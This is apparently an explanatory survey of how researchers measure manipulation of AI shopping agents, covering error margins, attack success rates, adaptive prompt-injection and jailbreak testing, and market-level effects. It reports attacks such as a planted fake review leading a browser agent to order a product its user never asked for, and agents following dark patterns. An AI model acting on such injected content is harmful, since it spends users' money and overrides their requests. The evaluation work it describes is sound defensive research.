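| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 20.8% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 81.0% |

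Agents triggered the patterns about twice as often as people did. During development, Cuvin and colleagues had an AI agent attempt each generated task and used its results to make the pattern harder to avoid, which could favour patterns that fool agents in particular. They limited this risk by running the process only once, and the gap between agents and people was almost as large on the real websites, so the process probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

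The gap also varies by type of pattern. Claims about what other people are doing, such as how many are viewing an item, worked on agents 60% to 94% of the time and on people 18% of the time. These patterns are the most like the bestseller cues a seller might use. Sneaking, in which a site quietly adds costs or products, fooled people in 55% of attempts and o3 in 50%.

The overall rate still doesn't show how often agents bought the wrong product. An agent asked to buy flowers can choose the right bouquet but also trigger the pattern by accepting a vase the site added. In other tasks, the unwanted outcome is unrelated to shopping, such as allowing notifications or giving away personal data. A purchase score would need to separate the chosen product from the extras and the price paid.

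### A fake deal in November 2026

Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026) reports on a newer test of whether shopping agents will buy a fake deal. Agents bought it 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did, so the other agents must have bought it more than 37% of the time on average.

Because the models differ so much, the overall figure is a poor guide to any one agent. A rate of zero is most reassuring when the agent still buys genuine bargains, since an agent that refused every discount would also score zero.

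## How certain are the reported numbers?

Every score in these studies comes from a limited number of runs, so repeating an experiment would give a slightly different score. Some published differences between scores are too small to be reliable, but others are so large that this variation hardly matters.

### The margin on a single rate

In the CPS shopping test, GPT-4.1 picked the target in 71 of 100 rounds after Jiang and colleagues had changed both its text and its image. The standard error measures how much such a rate would typically vary between repeats:

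standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of runs, so the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 62% to 80%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeats. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 61% to 79%.

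Changing only the text gave 67%. The standard error of a difference between two separate sets of runs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 6.5 points here. The 4-point gap therefore has a margin of about 13 points either way, so the image could have lowered the result by as much as 9 points or raised it by as much as 17. An 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap would require about 2,100 rounds per condition.

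For VAF, Yu and colleagues ran 50 trials of each visual change on each page, which gives a margin of error of roughly 19 points on a difference for one agent on one page. Averaging over the five pages gives 250 trials and a margin of about 9 points. OpenAI's agent rose from 36% to 50% with an orange background, which is probably not due to chance, at least on those pages.

Margins of error shrink when rates are close to 0% or 100%. When Yu and colleagues moved the target to the middle of the Booking page, UI-TARS went from clicking on it in 9 of 50 trials (18%) to none. That drop would rarely happen by chance, even though it is under 19 points. A score of zero still has a margin of error, because an agent that makes no errors in 50 runs could have a true error rate as high as about 6%.

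### Testing many changes at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about 5% of cases where no effect exists. VAF has up to 960 combinations of change, page and agent. If none of the changes had any effect, testing all 960 combinations would produce about 48 false positives, or about 96 if the researchers tested separately for a rise and a fall at 5% each.

Yu and colleagues appear to mark significance for each change as a whole, not for individual combinations. With 48 tests, we would expect two or three false positives by chance, or about five if they tested in both directions. Chance could therefore explain the few typefaces that reached significance, but not the six of seven background colours that did.

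The 48 tests also share clean runs. With only 50 clean trials per agent and page, the clean rate could easily come out 6 points too low. Every change on that page would then look 6 points more effective than it was.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 48 would have to pass at about 0.1% instead of 5%. Such a strict threshold can hide real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, which suits a broad search like VAF better. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles multiple tests, as well as the clustered and paired data described below.

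### Why more runs can't replace more products

The standard error formula assumes that every run gives independent information, but 50 runs with the same speaker mostly show how the agent treats that speaker. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster.

In the PRAC shop, the clean selection rates of the 40 targets had a standard deviation of 14.5 points after Seip and Hein removed the noise from repeated sampling. Dividing 14.5 by √40 gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the average rate. More runs of the same 40 products can't reduce this error. Treating one model's 5,000 clean runs as independent would give about 0.6 points, a quarter of the right figure.

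For a fixed number of runs, testing more products fewer times each gives a more precise estimate. With 250 runs, a clean rate of 20% and this spread, the standard error is about 6.9 points when 5 products are tested 50 times each, and about 2.5 points when 250 products are tested once each.

Seip and Hein separate the two sources of variation for each model and type of system prompt. The table gives four of their results. All values after the selection rate are in percentage points.

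| Condition | Selection rate | Spread between targets | Sampling noise per target | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V, clean, main system prompt | 21.9% | 16.5 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| EvoCUA, clean, other prompts asking for reasoning | 21.3% | 6.1 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-VL, clean, prompts asking only for an action | 20.1% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, altered, prompts asking only for an action | 80.9% | 25.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

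For GLM-4.6V, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.6 points, while doubling the number of products would reduce it to about 2.0. Extra runs would help much more with EvoCUA, because most of its variation is sampling noise. Kimi-VL's standard error is very small because the model tends to pick the first product, so the small error doesn't show that its product preferences were measured precisely.

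The ± figures in Seip and Hein's main results are the spread between targets, not error margins. Their headline rate of 83.7% has a ± of 21.4, but its standard error is only about 3.4 points.

Ignoring clusters is a common mistake in AI evaluation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error for a reading test with several questions per passage was three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

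Clustering also matters in the ACES experiment with rewritten descriptions, where GPT-4.1's average gain was 5.6 points. The standard error was about 1.3 points, roughly what 1,600 independent runs per condition would give. That error is suitable for a claim about the eight products tested, but a claim about products in general has to account for how much the gain varied between them. Two gains were 21.8 and 16.3 points and the other six averaged about 1, so the standard error is at least 3 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the experiment can't rule out an average gain of zero across products in general.

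That interval already includes a correction for the small number of products. With eight clusters, the standard error is multiplied by 2.36 instead of 1.96, and with VAF's five pages the multiplier would be 2.78. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the standard methods for clustered data also underestimate the error when there are few clusters. Even after any statistical correction, five pages are weak evidence about the whole web.

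### Comparing matched pages

When the clean and manipulated runs use the same shuffles, as in ACES, much of the noise from changing rivals and positions cancels out.

The analysis has to treat each matched pair of pages as one observation. A pair scores +1 if the agent switches to the target, −1 if it switches away from it and 0 otherwise. The average score is the selection shift, and its standard error is calculated from the spread of the scores.

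Suppose an agent picks the target on 20 of 100 clean pages and on 35 of the 100 manipulated versions, a shift of 15 points. If the two sets are treated as separate, the margin of error is about 12 points. Comparing each page with its own manipulated version can narrow that margin. If the agent switched to the target on 15 pages and never switched away, the paired margin is only 7 points. If it switched to the target on 28 pages and away on 13, the paired margin is still 12 points, because the agent's choices on matched pages were no more alike than on unrelated pages and pairing had no shared variation to remove.

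With several runs per product, the researcher first averages the scores for each product and then calculates the standard error from the spread of those averages. This handles pairing and clustering together. Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only the summary figures:

standard error of the shift = √(*A*² + *B*² − 2*rAB*)

*A* and *B* are the standard errors of the clean and manipulated rates, and *r* is the correlation between them across products. Seip and Hein found that products the agents already favoured usually did better after manipulation too, so *r* is positive for most of their models and pairing reduces the error. If a paper doesn't report *r*, readers have to use the wider, unpaired margin.

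Pairing may also change the conclusion about CPS. Adding the altered image to the rewritten text raised the selection rate by an average of 3.5 points over eight comparisons. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. But the eight gains range from 0 to 8 points with a standard deviation of 2.6, while independent runs would typically produce a standard deviation of 6 or 7. The rounds may therefore have used the same pages and targets with and without the image. If so, the image's effect is small but probably real. The results for each page would settle the question.

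### Scoring the version that won

A manipulator usually tries many versions of a photograph or description and keeps the one that scores highest. That score depends partly on how effective the version is and partly on luck. Suppose ten versions all have a true selection rate of 30% and the researcher tests each one 50 times. The highest measured rate will still be about 40% on average.

A search that stops at a threshold has the same problem. TRAP's original threshold was more than 25 picks in 100 trials, which an image with a true pick rate of exactly 25% would pass about 45% of the time. If the researcher keeps making such images until one passes, five attempts are enough in about 95% of cases. Even if each image's true rate were 20%, which is below chance with four images, one would pass within 20 attempts about 84% of the time. If the trials that stop the search also provide the score,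 an ASR near 100% may mostly reflect how many images the researcher was willing to try.

How much this matters for TRAP depends on where its search stopped. Seip and Hein describe a search that continues until the model picks the image in at least 45 of 100 trials. An image with a true rate of 25% would almost never reach 45 picks, so luck couldn't explain a high ASR under that rule. The selection rates could still be inflated, because an image with a true rate of 35% would do so about 2% of the time, and a long search gives it many chances.

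The remedy is to freeze the final version and score it on fresh trials, preferably with new rivals, as Seip and Hein did. The same remedy applies to VAF's rankings. UI-TARS clicked on the target most often when the target's text was largest, in 41% of trials compared with 26% on the original pages. Luck alone would put the best of 48 equally good changes about 6 points above their average, so the 15-point gain is probably real but overstated. Retesting only the top few changes would give a fairer estimate.

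Fresh trials of the winning version correct its score but don't show how many other versions failed. Seip and Hein point out that a seller can also test several images and upload the best one, so the best result is a fair measure of what a patient seller could achieve. Readers also need the number of attempts, because a manipulation that works once in 50 tries takes the seller much more effort than one that works every time.

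### Errors that more runs don't reduce

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues that a larger sample can't correct error from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature, because that error affects every run. Adding test items still narrows the usual confidence interval, which makes it more misleading.

The system prompt can greatly change the measured effect. In Seip and Hein's shop, Qwen3-VL picked a product with a visible text overlay in 24% of runs with one system prompt and 57% with another. A study that used only one of these prompts could run 10,000 trials and report a precise figure that didn't apply to the other.

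Seip and Hein exclude invalid runs, but for some models the share of invalid runs differs between conditions. With two of the system prompts, 23.4% of Kimi-VL's clean runs were invalid, compared with 5.8% of its manipulated runs. In invalid runs, Kimi-VL sometimes clicked on a filter instead of a product, while EvoCUA often kept scrolling.

We can't know what the agent would have picked in the invalid runs, but counting them all as misses gives the lowest possible selection rate, and counting them all as picks of the target gives the highest. For Kimi-VL, the clean rate lies between 14.4% and 37.9% and the manipulated rate between 91.0% and 96.8%, so the shift is at least 53 percentage points.

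For EvoCUA with the same prompts, 38.4% of clean runs and 30.0% of manipulated runs were invalid. If every invalid clean run had ended with the target and every invalid manipulated run had missed it, the rates would be 50.9% and 51.0%, a shift of only 0.1 points. That is very unlikely. Counting all invalid runs as misses is more plausible and gives a shift of 38.5 points, compared with 49.3 when they are excluded.

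**Model judges.** When a second model decides whether a run counts as a success, its mistakes affect the score:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The paper also cites a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

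Clicks and add-to-cart calls can be counted without a judge model, which is an advantage of measuring choices. VAF's mention rate does depend on a judge, Qwen3-14B. If an orange background led an agent to write "the orange listing" instead of the product's name, the judge might not count it as a mention. That could partly explain why GLM-4.1v-9B seemed to mention the target less often with an orange background while clicking on it far more. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand, separately for the clean and manipulated runs, would show whether this happened.

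Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it writes an answer. Lowering it to zero makes results look more stable, but Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Suppose an agent chooses between two speakers, and a manipulation raises the rate at which it picks the target from 49% to 51%. At temperature zero, the agent would always take the more likely option, so the rate could jump from 0% to 100%. Repeating the run would give the same answer or nearly the same one. *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that models can vary between runs even under settings meant to prevent it, and that the verdicts of model judges can vary too.

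Seip and Hein used a temperature of 0.7 and then tried others. Qwen3-VL's results hardly changed. With the prompts that gave EvoCUA many invalid runs, its rate with altered images fell from 79.1% with no randomness to 65.4% at a temperature of 1.0. Two studies could differ by this much because of temperature alone.

**Model updates.** A silent update may explain the drift in Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias. Such an update is less likely to distort the results if the researcher alternates clean and manipulated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model when nothing has changed. For shopping agents, the researcher would do one set of clean runs at the start and another at the end. If the two sets differ by as much as the claimed effect, the experiment can't support the claim.

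### Can ASRs from different studies be compared?

Attack success rates (ASRs) usually can't be compared meaningfully. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the ASRs estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. Their examples concern jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the argument applies to shopping agents too.

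In one study, a new jailbreak had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to work, while the older method got a single attempt. A method that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the gap is approximate, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

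The scores for manipulated choices aren't directly comparable. TRAP's 100% is a percentage of images, while CPS's 71% and PRAC's 83.7% are percentages of runs. PRAC also used pages with five items rather than CPS's eight, and its researchers had white-box access, which CPS's did not. PRAC's higher score therefore doesn't mean its method would work better for a real seller.

Comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons across studies if every method gets the same targets, pages, models and number of attempts. Across studies, comparing selection shifts instead of ASRs at least removes differences in the clean rate, but the number of items, the request and the manipulator's access still have to match.

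### What a paper should report

Miller recommends printing the standard error beside every score, along with the number of questions and clusters. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define exactly what the ASR estimates and to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and method. For a test of manipulated choice, a paper should give at least:

- the selection rate in the clean and manipulated conditions and the shift between them, with a 95% interval that takes account of clusters and pairing;
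- the number of products, pages and requests, and the number of runs for each;
- the exact rule for a success, including how many attempts the manipulator gets;
- how many versions the researchers tried, how they chose the final one, and its score on fresh trials;
- every comparison they made, including those that found nothing, and any correction for multiple tests;
- invalid runs in each condition, with the highest and lowest shifts they allow;
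- the model version, dates, temperature and system prompts;
- the result for every run, so that others can recalculate the score with a different formula.

Most of the headline figures fit in one line. For GLM-4.6V with PRAC's main system prompt, it would read: "40 products, 25 matched pages each; clean rate 21.9% (standard error 2.8 points); manipulated rate 82.5% (standard error 2.3 points); shift 60.6 points (95% margin at most about 7 points); invalid runs 0.3% clean, 1.6% manipulated."

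## Do the scores predict what happens to real users?

A score measures what one agent did on one set of pages. Using it to predict what happens to real users requires further assumptions, for example that shoppers use similar agents and that they are worse off when manipulated content changes the agent's choice. If these assumptions are wrong, the score can overstate or understate the harm to users.

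### From a high score to a present danger

The largest effects of altered photographs were measured on models that today's shopping agents probably don't use. PRAC reached its 83.7% on small open-weight models, and its images had almost no effect on two commercial ones. The commercial models tested in E-ShopBench date from 2024. These results are a good reason to test current models but poor estimates of how often an agent goes wrong in late 2026. The fake-deal test from November 2026, in which agents bought the deal 37% of the time, is better evidence of a current problem.

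The total harm also depends on how much agents buy. Suppose they place 0.05% of orders in every product category, roughly their share on Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. If a new photograph raises a seller's selection rate by 15 percentage points with every agent, the seller gains 0.0075% of the category's orders, or fewer than one in 10,000. This effect on the market is small today, but it would grow with agents' share of orders. The harm to a user whose agent buys the wrong thing doesn't depend on that share.

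Most tests also put everything on one screen. An agent in a real shop could correct a bad first impression by opening the product page, but it might not look. Wadi and Ma tested this with Tool-Lab, in which a model has to request each piece of product information separately. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, reports the results for eight models choosing between coffees:

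| User's goal | Lowest unit price chosen, free inspection | Lowest unit price chosen, $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and each look cost money, the models often skipped the package weight, which they needed to work out the unit price. The simulated charge of $10 per look is unrealistically high for coffee, so the 29% shouldn't be taken as a forecast. But real agents also have reasons to look less, because every page takes time and computing power. An agent that looks less may rely more on the title and picture in the search results, both of which a seller can change. A one-screen test would then understate the effect of the manipulation.

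### From a low score to safety

An agent can get a low score because it never encountered the manipulated content. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the release announcement for a browser agent, avoids this problem by counting only the attacks that reached the model. Claude Opus 4.5 encountered fewer of the planted instructions than newer models did but followed the largest share of those it encountered, so dividing by all attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

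The attack may also have been weak. On Anthropic's original browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without extra safeguards. The company then retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional testers, which succeeded 3.8% of the time against the same model.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, describes an attempt to test the method with software that improves its attacks by trial and error. The software received no signal about which attempts were better, so it could not learn from them. The researchers rightly declined to count its failure as evidence that their agent was robust.

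A fixed set of attacks is a particularly poor test of a defence, because a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. An adaptive test lets the attacker do this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

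Newer models have the same problem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon, which the researchers attacked using another copy of the same model. The target resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the maximum budget. Researchers who claim a model is robust therefore need to state how much effort the attacker was allowed.

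The number of attempts can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% within 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

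These studies concern planted instructions, but the reasoning also applies to choices. If ten altered photographs don't shift an agent's picks, we know only that those ten don't work. An adaptive test of an agent's choices would let the manipulator revise the listing after seeing what the agent picked. Several studies of rewording already do this. Tests of defences do so less often, although Seip and Hein prepared images to survive compression.

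A defence can also score well by making the agent useless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much of its normal work a defended agent can still do, and how often it asks the user for approval. In a shopping test, an agent that ignores every change in a listing would have a selection shift of zero but would miss better deals, so the test could also check whether the agent still responds to a real price cut.

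### What the developers' published rates cover

Anthropic publishes detailed attack rates for its browser agents in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its models. For the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. All the models used extended thinking. "Auto mode" in the table is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
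|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

In the August 2026 announcement for Claude in Chrome, the rate with safeguards was also zero for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios so that the agent would always see the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the attacks are a fixed collection. According to the September card, testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on later models. Someone who developed new attacks against the current safeguards might succeed more often.

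These rates don't measure biased choices. Anthropic counts an attack as successful when the agent obeys a hidden instruction, and it designed the safeguards to prevent that. One safeguard looks for text that resembles an injected instruction, and another checks whether the agent's next action matches the user's request. A flattering description contains no instruction, and buying the speaker it describes fits the user's request. An agent could score 0% on this test and still pick whichever speaker has the most persuasive listing.

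A benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan provides comparable figures for other developers' models. It covers coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface, and the harms it tests include data theft, destruction of data and unintended payments, so it doesn't measure biased choices either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the most robust model from another company) and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison in a document that promotes its own model, and the models didn't all have the same safeguards.

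Rates on the same benchmark can quickly go out of date. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in its own system card and 4.8% in the September one, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then announced a newer model on 9 November, so the September figures describe its predecessor.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the zero rate a big deal, partly because OpenAI said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. The improvement is real, but a report from Seoul National University gives reason for caution.

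### A fake review that made agents click

In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi describes a 2026 attack on three browser agents: Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source tool Nanobrowser. The researchers planted one fake product review on a shopping page, and the agents clicked buttons their users had not intended them to click. In one case, a user asked Claude for Chrome only to summarise the reviews, but it ordered a product. According to Choi, the attack still works on recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

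With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in only 1 of 129 scenarios. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure Choi describes, because the agents may have had different safeguards switched on. The attacks also differed in type. Choi attributes the failure to the agent treating an outsider's data as trustworthy, which a test built around hidden instructions might not cover.

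The Seoul report is valuable because it concerns products that people use. It shows that content from an ordinary customer account can cause a purchase, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The user hadn't asked the agent to buy anything, so the purchase wasn't a biased choice among several products. Asking the user to confirm every order would stop this purchase, but it wouldn't stop most purchases that result from biased choices.

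### From a shift to a loss

A selection shift measures what the seller gains. To measure what the user loses, a researcher has to compare the item the agent picked with the best one available:

loss = (value of the best item − its price) − (value of the chosen item − its price)

An item's value here is the most the user would pay for it. Suppose an agent would normally pay $50 for a speaker the user values at $70, which leaves the user $20 better off. An altered photograph leads the agent to pay $55 for a speaker the user values at $65, which leaves the user $10 better off, a loss of $10. If the photograph changes 15 picks in every 100, the average loss is $1.50 per purchase. If it led the agent to an equally good speaker at the same price, the same shift would cost users nothing, and if it led to a better one at that price, they would gain.

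In a right-answer task, the loss can be much larger. The altered photographs in E-ShopBench made GPT-4o pick the expensive item 39 percentage points more often, and each of those picks cost at least $150 extra. Assuming the expensive item was no more useful to the user, the average loss was at least $58 per purchase.

Value is harder to record than price. The researcher can state the user's preferences in the request and count how many the chosen product fails to meet, giving more weight to strict requirements than to mild wishes. In a free-choice task, the researcher could instead show people the two products with their original listings and ask which they would rather have at the listed prices. Either way, the researcher has to subtract the loss in the clean runs.

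*A Cue's Hidden Price* also expresses influence in money, by measuring how much more a seller could charge. On $100 headphones, a sentence that offsets a 21.4% price rise would let the seller charge about $21.40 more, but the user loses that amount only if the seller raises the price.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) makes a similar conversion for skincare products. Authoritative-sounding claims, including fabricated clinical evidence, helped an unknown brand as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. If the evidence is false, these figures give a rough idea of how much worse a product could be and still compete.

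A perfectly accurate recommendation can still leave someone worse off. Guo and colleagues show this in a mathematical model of an assistant that recommends a shopper's two best options and lets the shopper choose. Some people who would otherwise have bought the best product switch to a mid-quality one because its lower price stands out when the two appear side by side. They lose more in quality than they save in money, even though the best product is still on the list and has become cheaper. A test that checked only whether the assistant ranked products correctly would miss this loss.

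### When sellers and platforms respond

Most tests keep prices and rival listings fixed. In a real market, sellers would adjust both once they learned how agents choose, and this can reverse a ranking of agents. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated two companies selling subscriptions with complicated fees to a language model. The model picked the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it instead received the verified total cost of each offer.

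The calculator was also better for consumers on average across every combination of prices and fee descriptions that the sellers could use. Ning then identified the stable combinations, in which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price or description. In the worst stable case for consumers, they were 53 units better off with verified totals and 33 with the calculator, measured in the simulation's currency. An agent that makes few mistakes can still do badly if it makes them where the sellers profit most. The 20-unit difference is uncertain, though. When Ning recalculated the stable combinations with resampled scenarios, it ranged from 13 units in the calculator's favour to 34 in favour of verified totals.

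Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, found a less dramatic effect in a simulated car-rental market where language models played both renters and sellers. Assistants that could act for renters saved them $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't respond. The saving fell to $8.70 after sellers adapted, mainly by raising the daily rate. Despite the higher rates, spending by renters without an assistant rose by only about $0.40 a day, and the true change could easily be zero.

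Manipulation could be more profitable when many agents share a model. Human shoppers have different weaknesses, so a trick that works on one often fails on another. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that agents running on the same model respond much more uniformly, giving sellers a single target. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that systematic distortions in agents' choices could also change demand for a product, and therefore its price. Honest sellers could then lose customers even if their products were better and cheaper.

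Affonso simulated a shop with six sellers and a platform that all learn by trial and error which tactics pay. The shopping agent is a formula with built-in biases. The table compares the benefit to consumers (the quality of what they buy minus its price) with the benefit in a fair market.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer benefit |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
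| Sellers and platform | −37.1% |

In the simulation, consumers gained when only sellers manipulated, because the better sellers had higher margins and could afford to manipulate more. This finding depends heavily on the simulation's cost assumptions. A real seller of poor products may also have high margins, and rewriting a description costs almost nothing. The simulation is still a useful warning about scores, because the same seller tactics helped consumers when the platform gave quality some weight in its ranking and badly harmed them when it ranked products only by what sellers paid.

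### When every seller manipulates at once

A test with a single target measures the advantage of being the only manipulator. If all five sellers on a PRAC page altered their photographs, they couldn't all reach a selection rate of 83.7%. Their rates can add up to at most 100%, so they would average 20% or less, about the same as before. Allouah and colleagues' tests of rewritten descriptions have the same limitation.

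Chu and Hou tested what happens as more sellers add authoritative claims to their product descriptions. They gave three models a list of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and ingredients, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. The well-known brand's description stayed neutral, while some of the invented brands added claims to theirs. Invented brands that added none received no recommendations, so the last column shows the remaining picks divided among those that did.

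| Invented brands making claims | Picks for the well-known brand | Picks per brand making claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

A test in which only one brand used the tactic would have shown a selection shift of 80 points. When all nine brands used it, each gained less than one point, and the models again chose the familiar brand.

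Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison fits only loosely, because the invented brands received nothing when nobody made claims. They were therefore slightly better off when all of them did, unless writing the claims cost more than the extra sales brought in. Each brand still had a clear incentive to make claims, because a brand that stayed out got nothing.

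*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) is a better example of the dilemma. The researchers asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained a manipulation. A seller did better by manipulating, whatever its rivals did. But as more sellers did so, Bing and Perplexity ended up recommending the products less often overall than when nobody manipulated. In a related test with plugins, Claude responded to competing manipulations by recommending only a neutral source or nothing at all.

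When the manipulations cancel out, the effect on users depends on how the agent then chooses. If it chooses by price and ratings, users may lose very little. If it chooses by famous name, newer companies with equally good products will struggle to sell anything. If it chooses by list position, as some buyers in *Toolflation* did, its choices may be hardly better than random.

The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends running each test with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents altered. On a page listing eight speakers, that would mean altering none, two, four, six and all eight. At each step, the researcher would record how often the agent picks altered and unaltered listings. This would show how much honest sellers lose and whether the manipulators' gains last as more listings are altered.

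### Why simplified tests are still useful

A mock shop in which only the photograph differs can show that the photograph changed an agent's picks. A company needs to know the cause to fix the problem, so a more realistic test isn't always better.

Simple tests are also easy to repeat. The procedure in *A Cue's Hidden Price* takes 1,152 short trials per sentence, and the researchers released their materials so others can run it on new models. They also ran it on Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. Most of the sentences had little effect on Jev's choices, but the strongest claims about popularity still influenced them. A developer could run such a test after every update to catch shifts like the one in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

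Some warnings have to come from artificial tests. Agents still place few orders, so sellers have had little reason to manipulate them, and sales data may not show a problem until it is widespread. Developers can use a weakness found in a small open model to decide what to look for in larger ones, even if the larger models score differently.

Simplified tests can also supply numbers for studies of whole markets. Affonso based the simulated agent's position bias partly on measurements from ACES. Without such measurements, Affonso would have had to guess how strong the bias was, though ACES couldn't show what would happen once a platform and its sellers began exploiting it.
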